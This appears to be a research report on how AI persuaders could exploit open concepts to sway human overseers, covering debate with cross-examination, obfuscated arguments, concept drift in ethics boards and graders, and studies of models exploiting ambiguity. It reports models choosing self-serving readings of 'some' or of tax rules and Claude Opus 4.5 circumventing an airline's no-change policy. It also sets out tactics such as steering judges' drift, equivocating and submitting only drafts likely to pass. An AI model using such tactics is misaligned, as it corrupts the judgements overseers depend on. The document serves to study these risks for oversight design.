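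The opponent can catch a debater who gives different answers at different times by putting the same question to a moderate number of copies of the debater, perhaps ten, and choosing which answer to show. If each copy picks a meaning by tossing a coin, ten copies will contradict one another 99.8% of the time. Even if each copy has a 90% chance of giving the same answer, there is a 65% chance of at least one contradiction. The rule also puts some pressure on honest debaters, because one who gives a stray answer 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of giving at least one in ten tries.

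The dishonest debater's remaining option is to refuse to answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question and, if that failed, point out the evasion to the judge. They thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

Saved copies of a debater are easy to produce when the debater is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that one can query the same model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed. The OpenAI team could not copy its human debaters, so it had to approximate. If a debater gave an unexpected answer about a word, the two sides could return to the round where the word first appeared and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. Under another plan, a teammate who had seen only the earlier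 part of the debate would answer the question.

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples. That is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than a success rate measured against the 90% target.

### The theoretical gain

The theoretical case is stronger. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the problem, for instance as its square or cube. In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, debate can lead a judge with limited time to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Ordinary debate can't go further, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could find the winner by searching all possible debates.

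Debate with cross-examination can settle any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. An example is a puzzle with so many squares that nobody could read a completed grid. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE and, most theorists believe, much more.

Barnes and colleagues use a long computation to explain the gain. Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false result for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The opponent tries to find the error by asking for the machine's state at the midpoint, deciding which half contains a mistake, and repeating the process on that half. A hundred halvings would reduce the dispute to a single step. But each state is too long for the judge to read, so the debater can only describe it vaguely. Many interpretations of the midpoint description may fit the first half and many others the second, even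 if none fits both. The debater can then interpret the description differently for each half, as with the word "displacement".

With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies of the debater from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state. The copies have no information about which half the opponent will challenge, so their answers can agree only if they are based on a definite state for every moment. The opponent can then find the faulty step and show the judge the few bits involved. If the debater changes one of those bits, a copy's answer reveals the contradiction.

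Later theory also shows that the judge might have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" in a looser sense, without saved copies. One side writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to one alleged error. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs only 23 bits. Twenty bits identify the gate, one gives its claimed output and two give its inputs. This works because everyone knows in advance what each gate is supposed to do.

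These results describe optimal play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that when a method "accesses" a class, a person who knew the model was playing optimally would be right to trust its answer, but might still be unable to verify it. Training may not produce optimal play. Each debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium.

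### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination also requires the honest debater to know where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often keep the honest debater from finding it by using what they called obfuscated arguments.

To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues:

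1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each statement again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, so an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. This works even if every word in the argument has a fixed meaning. Saved copies will answer questions about those meanings consistently, but their answers won't help the opponent find the false claim.

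The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also need hundreds of steps and a dishonest opponent can always say that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the theoretical guarantee shrinks from NEXP to MA, a much smaller class made up, roughly, of problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out in full and check with the help of some randomness.

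So cross-examination protects a judge from equivocation only when the argument is small enough for the honest debater to search. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a newer protocol aimed at this problem, but it drops the exchange of counterarguments. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists restoring counterarguments and cross-examination to the protocol as an open problem.

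### Later tests

No later trial seems to have tested whether questioning saved copies helps a judge detect deliberate equivocation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used free-text debates in which judges could ask questions, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how debate affected judges' accuracy.

The closest experiments look for contradictions in a single model's statements. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model questioned another about a factual claim and then decided whether the claim was true. For example, one model named Hera as the Greek god of marriage, then named Hymenaeus when questioned. Across four sets of factual questions, the method caught over 70% of false claims, and over 80% of the claims it rejected were false. But these were mostly ordinary mistakes by models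 with no incentive to influence the verdict. The model being questioned could also see the earlier exchange, and a persuasive model that used it to keep its answers consistent would be harder to catch.

A smaller study, *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined something closer to equivocation. It describes a system that writes follow-up questions about a model's explanations. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model chose the Sikh guest and explained that this guest was "giving information". A natural follow-up is whether donating items counts as giving. In the best version of the system, 45% of the follow-up questions got the top rating from at least two of three human raters. In 30% of attempts, the system failed to produce a usable question and expected answer.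 The raters judged whether a question could expose a contradiction, so the study shows that software can write useful questions about a shifting word, but it doesn't show that a judge would reach better verdicts.

### A favourable definition, stated openly

Cross-examination defeats the iceberg argument because no single reading makes both steps true. Let R₁ be the set of readings on which X is true, and R₂ the set on which X implies Y. If R₁ and R₂ have no reading in common, the debater has to equivocate, and committing to one reading makes one of the steps false. If they overlap, the debater can choose a reading from the overlap, state it at the start and repeat it whenever asked.

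An open concept lets a persuader choose a favorable definition and use it consistently. Suppose the panel's rules require it to certify safe controllers, and it is judging the reliable controller without a human override. The persuader says that "safe" means failing no more than twice in a million hours, and ten saved copies of the persuader will all give the same definition. An opponent who says that "safe" also requires an override can be just as consistent. Both definitions are admissible ways to extend the concept, and cross-examination does not settle which one the panel should use.

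The panel still learns that the persuader's definition leaves out the override, which it might have missed if nobody had commented on the word "safe". The opponent can then ask whether anyone should run a machine that nobody can stop, which is the question the panel needs to answer.

The OpenAI team mostly kept such cases out of its experiments. It wanted questions with one clearly right answer, but while preparing the dishonest side, it found a reasonable case for a different answer to several promising ones. Later it added a "question-definer", a person who ruled on what a problem's wording meant without seeing the debate. Barnes and Christiano regarded arguments about definitions as mostly an artefact of their set-up. That view is sensible for a physics puzzle, where the definer can look at similar puzzles to see what the author usually assumes. It is less helpful when the panel wrote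 the rule itself and never considered controllers without an override.

One member of the team raised a similar problem in a reply to comments on the 2019 work. Within a debate, the rules define a debater's question by what a copy of that debater would have said about it when writing it. The team member was less sure how to define the human's opening question, and whether its meaning could include things the human did not yet know. A copy of the panel from the day it wrote its rules might also have no answer about the override.

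Another of the team's rules helps a little. Barnes and Christiano noticed that it can be unclear whether to call a statement true, as with "The King of France is bald", since France has no king. They therefore had debaters argue about which answer to a question is better, instead of whether a claim is true. Under this rule, "it rarely fails, but nobody can stop it" could beat both "it is safe" and "it is unsafe". A reader of the 2019 work made a similar point about "Are viruses alive?", which people have handled by describing the complications instead of insisting on a yes or no. The reader added that this may not work when someone has to choose between two actions, as the panel must when it decides whether to certify the controller.

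The instructions to the judge could even favour the persuader. Barnes and colleagues told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims, which encourages a judge to look for the liar. In an open case there may be no liar. An honest debater might say that past use of "safe" does not settle the matter. But Barnes and colleagues gave a similar reply, that it isn't really correct to call a claim true or false, as an example of a non-committal answer, which an opponent could show to the judge. A persuader with a precise definition may look more honest by comparison.

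A formal version of debate deals with this better. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a debater reviewing research has to estimate how likely a person is to say that a study has a clear methodological flaw. If the estimate is 75% and the opponent disputes it, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. A debater can therefore win by accurately reporting that people are divided. But the paper's guarantee covers only procedures that favour one final answer by a clear margin, so it doesn't cover a verdict that depends on a single word if raters are evenly split on that word. The theory also treats the raters' judgements as fixed, whereas a persuader tries to change them.

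A debater has some freedom even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a formal debate with cross-examination in which a debater must report probabilities accurately, within a small tolerance. It shows that the debater can adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a persuader that never contradicts itself can still choose which true things to mention about the controller, and in what order.

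A saved copy also commits the persuader to one meaning of "safe" for this controller only until the debate ends. The rules allow the persuader to start the next debate with a different meaning.

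## Shifting the boundary of a concept over many cases

A judge may evaluate an AI system thousands of times during training, and each verdict can influence the next. If the verdicts keep moving in one direction, they produce concept drift, a change over time in what judges count as an instance of a concept. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term for changes in the data a model receives.) If judges always held to their past verdicts, a persuasive AI could win only the cases those verdicts left open. But judges forget old verdicts, reinterpret them or hand over to new judges, and a reward model may learn mostly from recent data. A case that the concept once clearly excluded can then become open, and may later count as an ordinary instance.

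### How one verdict affects the next

An AI system might draft proposals for psychology experiments and gain when an ethics board approves them. One proposal it could submit comes from the materials for the experiments in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018). Researchers give participants a plant that causes itching, tell them it is a natural remedy for itching, and record the reaction. Levari and colleagues classed this proposal as ambiguous, based on ratings from members of the public.

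Suppose the board has approved deception that hurts nobody and rejected deception that injures people. The loop then runs like this:

1. The system submits the itching study and argues that an ethical experiment may cause brief discomfort.
2. The board approves it.
3. The verdict enters the record. Board members treat it as a precedent, and developers add it to the reward model's training data.
4. The retrained reward model gives higher scores to proposals that combine deception with discomfort.
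5. Training on those scores leads the system to draft more such proposals, some of them slightly more unpleasant.
6. The board now sees a different mix of proposals. A study that causes a mild rash looks like a small step from what the board already allows, and the loop starts again from there.

Steps 1 and 2 require only that a persuader wins an open case. Steps 3 to 5 are how training on human feedback normally works, and developers have seen them go wrong. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned to agree with users too much after updates based on preference data. They also ran one round of a milder loop, in which they tuned an automatic evaluator on researchers' ratings and then used it to choose what the same researchers rated next. Experiments on human judgement support step 6, though their results differ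 on which way the judge's standards shift.

None of the studies discussed here observed all six steps running together repeatedly, with the boundary moving further out each time, so this is an inference. None of them had a persuader steering the drift either.

A persuader could move a boundary much further than chance would, because random shifts mostly cancel out. Suppose each verdict moves the boundary one unit in a random direction. After 100 verdicts, it will typically be about 10 units from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of verdicts. If a persuader gets 60% of the verdicts to go in its preferred direction, the boundary moves 20 units that way on average. After 10,000 verdicts, chance alone typically moves the boundary about 100 units, while the persuader moves it 2,000 on average. A slight advantage that an evaluator would hardly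 notice in a single case can outweigh chance over many cases.

### When clear cases become rare

Levari and colleagues studied how judgements change when the mix of cases changes. In their first experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some participants, the researchers then cut that share in stages to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Participants who saw a constant mix judged the dots the same way at the end as at the start.

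The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when their share fell suddenly. It also persisted when participants were told to answer consistently and the five most consistent were promised $10. The researchers estimated that the shift was about 30% smaller with both the instruction and the payment than with neither, but the instruction alone did not reduce it. That experiment had 91 participants, and the other dot experiments had 21 to 39.

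Similar shifts occurred with more complex concepts. In another experiment, 48 participants judged whether faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare for some of them, those participants began to see milder faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to AI oversight, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. At first, a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. When that share fell to about 4% for some of the students, they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same pattern for judgements of mental illness, though the effects were small.

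This drift would hurt the persuader. A system that stops submitting clearly unethical experiments would make its board stricter about the itching plant.

An AI system might also benefit from reversing the change in the mix. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, participants called fewer of the intermediate dots blue. By analogy, the system could submit many clearly unethical proposals so that the itching-plant proposal seems mild by comparison. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiment had 22 participants and used only dots. Many of the clearly unethical proposals would also be rejected. If training scores each proposal separately, the system has no reason to submit them. It might have one if its reward depends on how many approvals it collects over a year.

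Rarity doesn't always widen a concept, either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast these results with many studies, mostly of visual search, in which people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. In those tasks, rarity makes people less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. The difference matters in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where fewer than 1% of cases contain a target (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

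*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that telling people whether each answer was correct can affect which way they shift. An ethics board can't get such feedback on an open case, because there may be no correct answer to report. Levari and colleagues say that the question they asked participants, "Is this dot blue?", also has no objectively correct answer. But their participants judged quickly and alone, with no written record to consult and nobody arguing with them. A real board would probably drift more slowly, though it is hard to say by how much.

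### Small steps can backfire

A familiar worry is that someone could lead a judge from a clear case to an absurd one by steps too small to object to. Philosophers study this as the "forced march" version of the sorites paradox, the puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap as someone removes one grain at a time.

Suppose a person sees 15 colour patches, ranging from clear green to clear blue, in random order, and their boundary between "green" and "blue" falls at patch 8. If they then see the patches in sequence, starting from green, they might keep saying "green" until patch 10, which psychologists call hysteresis, or switch early, at patch 6, which is called enhanced contrast. The worry that small steps could shift a concept's boundary depends on hysteresis.

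Experiments on how the order of judging affects colour categories have given mixed results. Raffman (2017), in *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, discusses an experiment she ran with the colour-vision psychologists Angela Brown and Del Lindsey. They varied only the order in which people judged the colours, and found both hysteresis and enhanced contrast. Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, looked for hysteresis in sequences from green to blue and from yellow to orange, and mainly found the reverse. People abandoned the starting category early, whether they chose between two colour names or answered yes or no about one. The effect did not appear when they matched colours without naming them, so it seems to come from applying the words.

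If ethics boards show enhanced contrast, a persuader that starts with harmless studies and adds a little discomfort each time will meet resistance sooner than one that submits the same studies in random order. The persuader would do better to start with clearly unethical studies and make each one slightly milder, because the board would stop saying "unethical" early. Under hysteresis, starting with harmless studies works better. Training that rewards approval can reinforce whichever order succeeds.

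A board that follows precedent has to stand by its earlier decisions, unlike the participants in the colour experiments. This may make its judgements persist when colour judgements often do not. A member who would reject the rash study on its own merits may still approve it because the board approved the itching plant last month.

Raffman also suggests that order effects are unavoidable if vague words are to apply to things that vary continuously, as colours do. If so, no human panel could fully pass a test that requires the same verdict whatever order the cases come in, and an evaluator could only measure how much the order changes the verdict.

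### Criteria that follow the outputs

People who grade AI outputs also revise their standards as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. They asked nine practitioners who used language models at work to try a tool called EvalGen for judging how well a model had extracted names and other entities from tweets. A practitioner marks a sample of outputs good or bad and lists criteria for a good output, and EvalGen selects automatic checks that agree with those marks.

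Grading requires criteria, but the practitioners also had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model produced. Two of them began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing that the outputs varied on this, they wanted to require only that most be proper nouns.

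Changing "all" to "most" did more than settle an open case. It made the model's ordinary behaviour the standard for judging the model. An output with one common noun clearly failed under the original rule but could pass under the new one, although nobody had argued that it should.

One of the same two practitioners also did the opposite, twice giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they did not think the output was bad. A single careful grader can therefore sometimes move the standard towards the outputs and sometimes keep a standard they no longer believe in.

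Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found criteria drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Domain experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after seeing an output. In the second phase, all three groups converged on features explicitly present in the output. Whoever chooses the outputs people see while forming their criteria therefore has some influence over those criteria. A dietitian who first sees a polished meal plan may write criteria about its layout and portion sizes, and forget to ask whether it suits a patient with kidney disease.

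Less helpful drift may come from fatigue. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, ran three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several language models. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but erroneous answers as credible. But the researchers deliberately changed the tasks and scoring forms between rounds, so the results may reflect those changes rather than a change in the evaluators.

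### The same idea, rated twice

To measure drift, an evaluator has to keep something constant. Zhang and colleagues asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The idea from the paper was the same in both waves, and the researchers did not know it would return. They rated every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

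The overall scores for the repeated idea had a test-retest reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score twice. Zhang and colleagues call this moderate. One researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that they had really changed their mind. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121). The researchers also did not significantly change how much weight they gave to each quality in their overall judgement. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards move in a particular direction.

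Between the waves, the team tuned an automatic evaluator to the first set of ratings. The evaluator then picked six ideas for each researcher from the same pool of 100 that had supplied the first six. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the old one, but the repeated idea gained 0.44 points without changing. After the team subtracted each researcher's own shift, the improvement became a loss of 0.16 points. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the same correction reduced a gain of 0.57 points to 0.12. Neither corrected difference was statistically significant.

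Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gains from tuning were transient may be too strong, because the confidence interval for the corrected change, −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain of 0.29. The correction also depends on how each person re-rated a single idea, and those ratings were noisy. Still, the experiment shows that drift in the judges could account for the whole improvement. An evaluator who had not repeated an idea could not have known this.

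Inconsistency can help a persuader even if nobody's standards change. The study puts the typical error in one overall score at about 1.6 points. Suppose a reviewer is equally inconsistent, approves anything that scores 8 or more, and would give a certain proposal a 6 on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the proposal has about a 10% chance of approval. Ten slightly different versions, judged independently, have about a 66% chance of getting at least one approval. If that approval becomes a precedent and the rejections aren't recorded, random errors will have moved the boundary in the persuader's favour.

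### Litigants who play for rules

Lawyers have long known that they can benefit from choosing which cases make the rules. Galanter (1974) observes in *Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* that courts work out their rules partly while deciding cases, for instance by applying old rules to new situations. Some outcomes then affect whole classes of later cases. Courts also lack the resources to hear every dispute in full, so they allow or even encourage the parties to settle.

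This benefits "repeat players", parties such as insurance companies that go to court repeatedly. Someone with a single claim mainly cares about winning it. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* explains that a repeat player can accept a heavy loss in one case to gain more over a series, and can "play for rules". It may quietly settle a case that it expects to lose or that might produce an unfavourable rule. It can also refuse to settle a small claim, because giving in would encourage the next claimant.

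An AI system can do something similar by dropping drafts before the board sees them. Suppose the board would approve half of a group of open proposals, and the system predicts the verdict correctly 80% of the time. If the system submits only the proposals it expects the board to approve, approvals will make up 80% of the record, even though the board judged every case honestly. A reward model trained on that record would probably overestimate how willing the board is to approve such proposals, and so would a new board member who read the files.

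*The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead* reports that a large body of research has found repeat players to be relatively successful. But much of it compares organisations with individuals, and organisations usually also have more money and better lawyers, so it doesn't show how much repeat players gain by choosing their cases. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A litigant needs its opponent's agreement to settle, whereas an AI system can discard a draft on its own. On the other hand, the board is also a repeat player and sees every submission, so it is more likely to notice a pattern than a person with one claim.

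Precedent is not the only way a decision can make a later one more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) examines how a decision that someone supports can increase the chance of a later one that they oppose, even when the first does not logically commit anyone to the second.

One mechanism is that a first step reduces the money or work needed for the next. Volokh imagines a city that installs street cameras without face recognition to deter crime. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition is fairly cheap, and voters who would have rejected the whole system at its full price may accept the addition. Similarly, an ethics board that has written a consent form and a follow-up procedure for the itching study can approve the rash study with little extra work.

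A law can also change attitudes, because people with no firm view may infer that what it permits is acceptable. New board members who learn what "ethical" means from past approvals would make the same inference, and a reward model has little besides past approvals to learn from. Volokh also discusses people's tolerance for small changes. Each step may seem too minor to fight, so nobody objects until the total change is large.

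These mechanisms don't make the later decision inevitable, and Volokh's argument rests on legal and political examples instead of experiments. But it does show that a persuader could benefit from a first approval even if the board explicitly refused to treat it as a precedent, because the consent form would still exist and the members would remember that nothing terrible happened.

### When drift is learning

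A good reply to all of this is that judges ought to change their minds. A board that never revised its first idea of an ethical experiment would keep its early mistakes. Shankar and colleagues compare the practitioners they studied to teachers who update a grading rubric as they discover what students get wrong. They doubt that more time would have settled the practitioners' criteria for good, because the criteria adapted to the outputs. They also note that courts never completely settle their standards.

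Whether a concept's boundary should shift depends partly on what the concept is for. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but that a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. The boundary of "safe" should shift in some cases and stay fixed in others. Doctors reasonably accept a riskier treatment when no better one exists, but a board that approves the rash study because the last ten proposals were worse makes the same kind of mistake as an officer who treats jaywalking as assault.

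One way to tell learning from drift is to ask what changed the judge's mind. Suppose the board became more lenient because follow-up interviews showed that participants did not mind the itching. It could have learned this from the interviews alone, whatever order the proposals came in. If it became more lenient only because of the proposals it had just seen, it would probably return to its earlier view after judging the same set in a different order. By this standard, the practitioners were learning when they added a criterion after seeing a new kind of error. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The two who wanted it may have realised that the original rule was stricter than their task required, or they may have got used to a mediocre model. Showing them outputs from a better model first would help to tell which explanation is right.

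A persuader can also exploit what the board correctly learns from past cases. Suppose the board interviews participants from 20 approved studies and finds that nobody objected to the deception. This is good evidence about those 20 studies, and the board would be right to take it into account. But if the system submitted only the studies it expected to go well, the interviews are much weaker evidence about deception in general.

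## What models have been shown to do with ambiguity and persuasion

To exploit an open concept, an AI system has to notice that a term has more than one reading, choose the reading that serves its goal, and persuade the judge to accept it. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. Models have shown each one in at least some tests, but those tests involved ring-giving games, airline bookings and members of the public, which are quite different from a specialist panel ruling on a new case.

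### One gold ring

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether a model notices an ambiguity and chooses the reading that suits its goal. In the simplest task, a model holds a stock of objects such as gold rings. Its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) tells it to keep as many as it can but also to comply with the user, who then asks for "some" of them. The model complies if it hands over several and refuses if it hands over none. If it hands over exactly one, it is exploiting a loophole, because "some" can literally mean one but usually implies more.

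Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave away a single object in 318 of 480 trials, or 66%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did much the same. Both did it whether they held 10 objects or 10,000. The object's price made no difference, whereas a person might give away a paper clip more readily than a sports car.

Ignorance doesn't explain this. The researchers separately asked each model whether the user wanted one object or more than one, and all but three of the smaller models answered correctly every time. Llama's written reasoning in one trial noted that "some" is ambiguous and then settled on the smallest quantity that would count. (Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, as Choi and colleagues point out.)

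Many models did not exploit the word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Qwen 2.5 models and several models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave away more than one object. The prompt also told the models to hoard rings, so the experiment does not show whether they would do so unprompted.

"Some" is also an odd stand-in for an open concept. Someone who asks for some rings and gets one can fairly complain, so past use arguably settles whether one ring counts as "some". Llama's reading therefore looks more like a bad-faith misreading than an admissible extension.

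### Reversing the stakes

A second task avoids that problem. Suppose a tax law charges 30% to anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10% to everyone else. The client lives in New York, is single and has donated to charity. The wording allows two readings, so the client owes 30% if the law means "(Texas and married) or charity" but 10% if it means "Texas and (married or charity)".

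A model that acts as the client's tax agent and answers 10% may be exploiting the ambiguity, or it may just group words that way by habit. To distinguish the two, Choi and colleagues gave each problem a twin with the percentages swapped, so that people who meet the condition pay 10% and everyone else pays 30%. A model that answered 10% the first time must answer 30% the second time if it keeps the same reading. If it answers 10% again, it has changed its reading because the other one became cheaper for the client.

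They score this with

100 × (o − p_low) / (p_high − p_low),

where o is the rate the model picks and the other two terms are the lower and higher rates on offer. Over a pair of twins, any fixed reading averages 50, and so does guessing. A perfect tax dodger scores 0. In a card-game version, where the model wants points, a perfect exploiter scores 100.

This is very useful for studying open concepts, because the evaluator can swap the stakes and see whether the system's reading follows its reward, without knowing which reading is correct.

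The larger models and the three commercial ones tended to favour the profitable reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so more than the other two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but still scored far below a perfect exploiter. When the client's circumstances left only one possible answer, the larger models followed the rule more than 90% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the more favourable number regardless of the rule.

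Choi and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the tax result. When asked which rate the government would prefer, many models picked the lower one, and Qwen 2.5 72B did so about 96% of the time. Some reasoned that high taxes depress revenue, in which case the lower rate would please both the client and the government. The card game is less affected by this problem because the larger models nearly always recognised that their opponent would want them to score fewer points. However, this doesn't show that they can recognise what a rule's author meant.

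The models that exploited ambiguity also differed between tasks. Llama exploited "some", while Claude and the largest Qwen model exploited the brackets more, so neither task alone is good evidence of a general disposition.

### Changing a ticket that can't be changed

Newer models have replaced all of these. More recent evidence comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, including an airline's service desk. The people who wrote its rules weren't trying to trick the model. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the benchmark expects the model to refuse when a customer asks for one.

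Claude Opus 4.5 often found one of two ways round the rule, according to the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) that Anthropic published with the model in November 2025. In some cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification". In others it upgraded the customer to a higher cabin and then changed the flights. The policy allowed upgrades, and it allowed flight changes in higher cabins. Nobody had told the model to look for such routes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions of it during training.

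The model's workarounds lowered its benchmark score, and its reasoning suggested sympathy for the customers, one of whom had to rebook after a death in the family. The model wasn't seeking approval, but it did choose a reading of "modification" that served a goal. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy said its purpose was to prevent every path to a modification.

It isn't obvious whether this was abuse. The launch announcement, as quoted in an engineer's blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card described the same route as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. If past use includes the purpose of a rule, as Fuller's truck suggests it should, the case was settled and the model got it wrong, but if only the wording counts, the model did nothing wrong.

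Other models handled the same clauses differently from one another. For *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) read the airline policy before looking at any model's behaviour and found 15 points where a competent agent could justify more than one action, which is close to this report's definition of an open case. Seven of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks depended on one of these points. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 each attempted every task four times. They succeeded in 37% of attempts at those seven tasks and 51% at the others. GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, Kimi tended to refuse them, and Mistral was the least consistent.

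Sometimes all three models chose the stricter reading. One clause allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The models took this to mean the customer must change or cancel first, so they withheld compensation that a model that always bent rules in the customer's favour would have paid. The benchmark's author had meant the lenient reading, so the models succeeded in one of 24 attempts at the two tasks involved.

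Cao did not reverse the stakes, and seven tasks is a small sample. The audit shows that current rules contain open cases and that models resolve them differently, but it does not show that models resolve them selfishly. The benchmark's maintainers also had trouble with these cases. When they revised the tasks, they permitted the upgrade route in one and refused it in another, without changing the clause that governs both.

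### When the reward favours loopholes

The airline models had not learned to exploit that policy. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested what happens when training rewards results under a set of rules. They took 32 real regulations that legislators or regulators had later amended to close loopholes, removed those amendments, and turned each regulation into a simulation. A model read the rules and the scoring criteria and proposed a strategy, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model predicted the outcome and scored it, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring strategies more likely.

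The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. The same model without this training found 54% when the researchers sampled it an equal number of times, so most of the ability was already there. That ability may partly reflect what the model had read, since the cases include well-known ones such as the "Texas two-step" bankruptcy. Training did make the search more precise. About 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a loophole that someone later closed, compared with 84% for simple sampling.

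These were gaps in rules of every kind, including thresholds and exceptions, so Liu and colleagues did not test open terms separately. Their experiment is still the best support for the idea that a reward that depends on the letter of a rule may be enough to make a system favour the letter over the rule's purpose, without any instruction to do so.

### Persuading the public

A persuader gains little from a favourable reading unless it can convince people to accept it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI's persuasive skill against that of expert humans in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

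The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 5.6.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, with messages of about 55 words (down from 294) and a wait of about 92 seconds before each one. The difference was then 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

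The explanation seems to be the number of claims made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered less, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

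Slowing the AI down therefore removes its advantage over coached debaters but not its influence, since the debaters shifted opinion by 9.7 points and the slowed AI matched them. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an oversight panel's verdict takes effect on the day it is given, so this later fading offers little protection.

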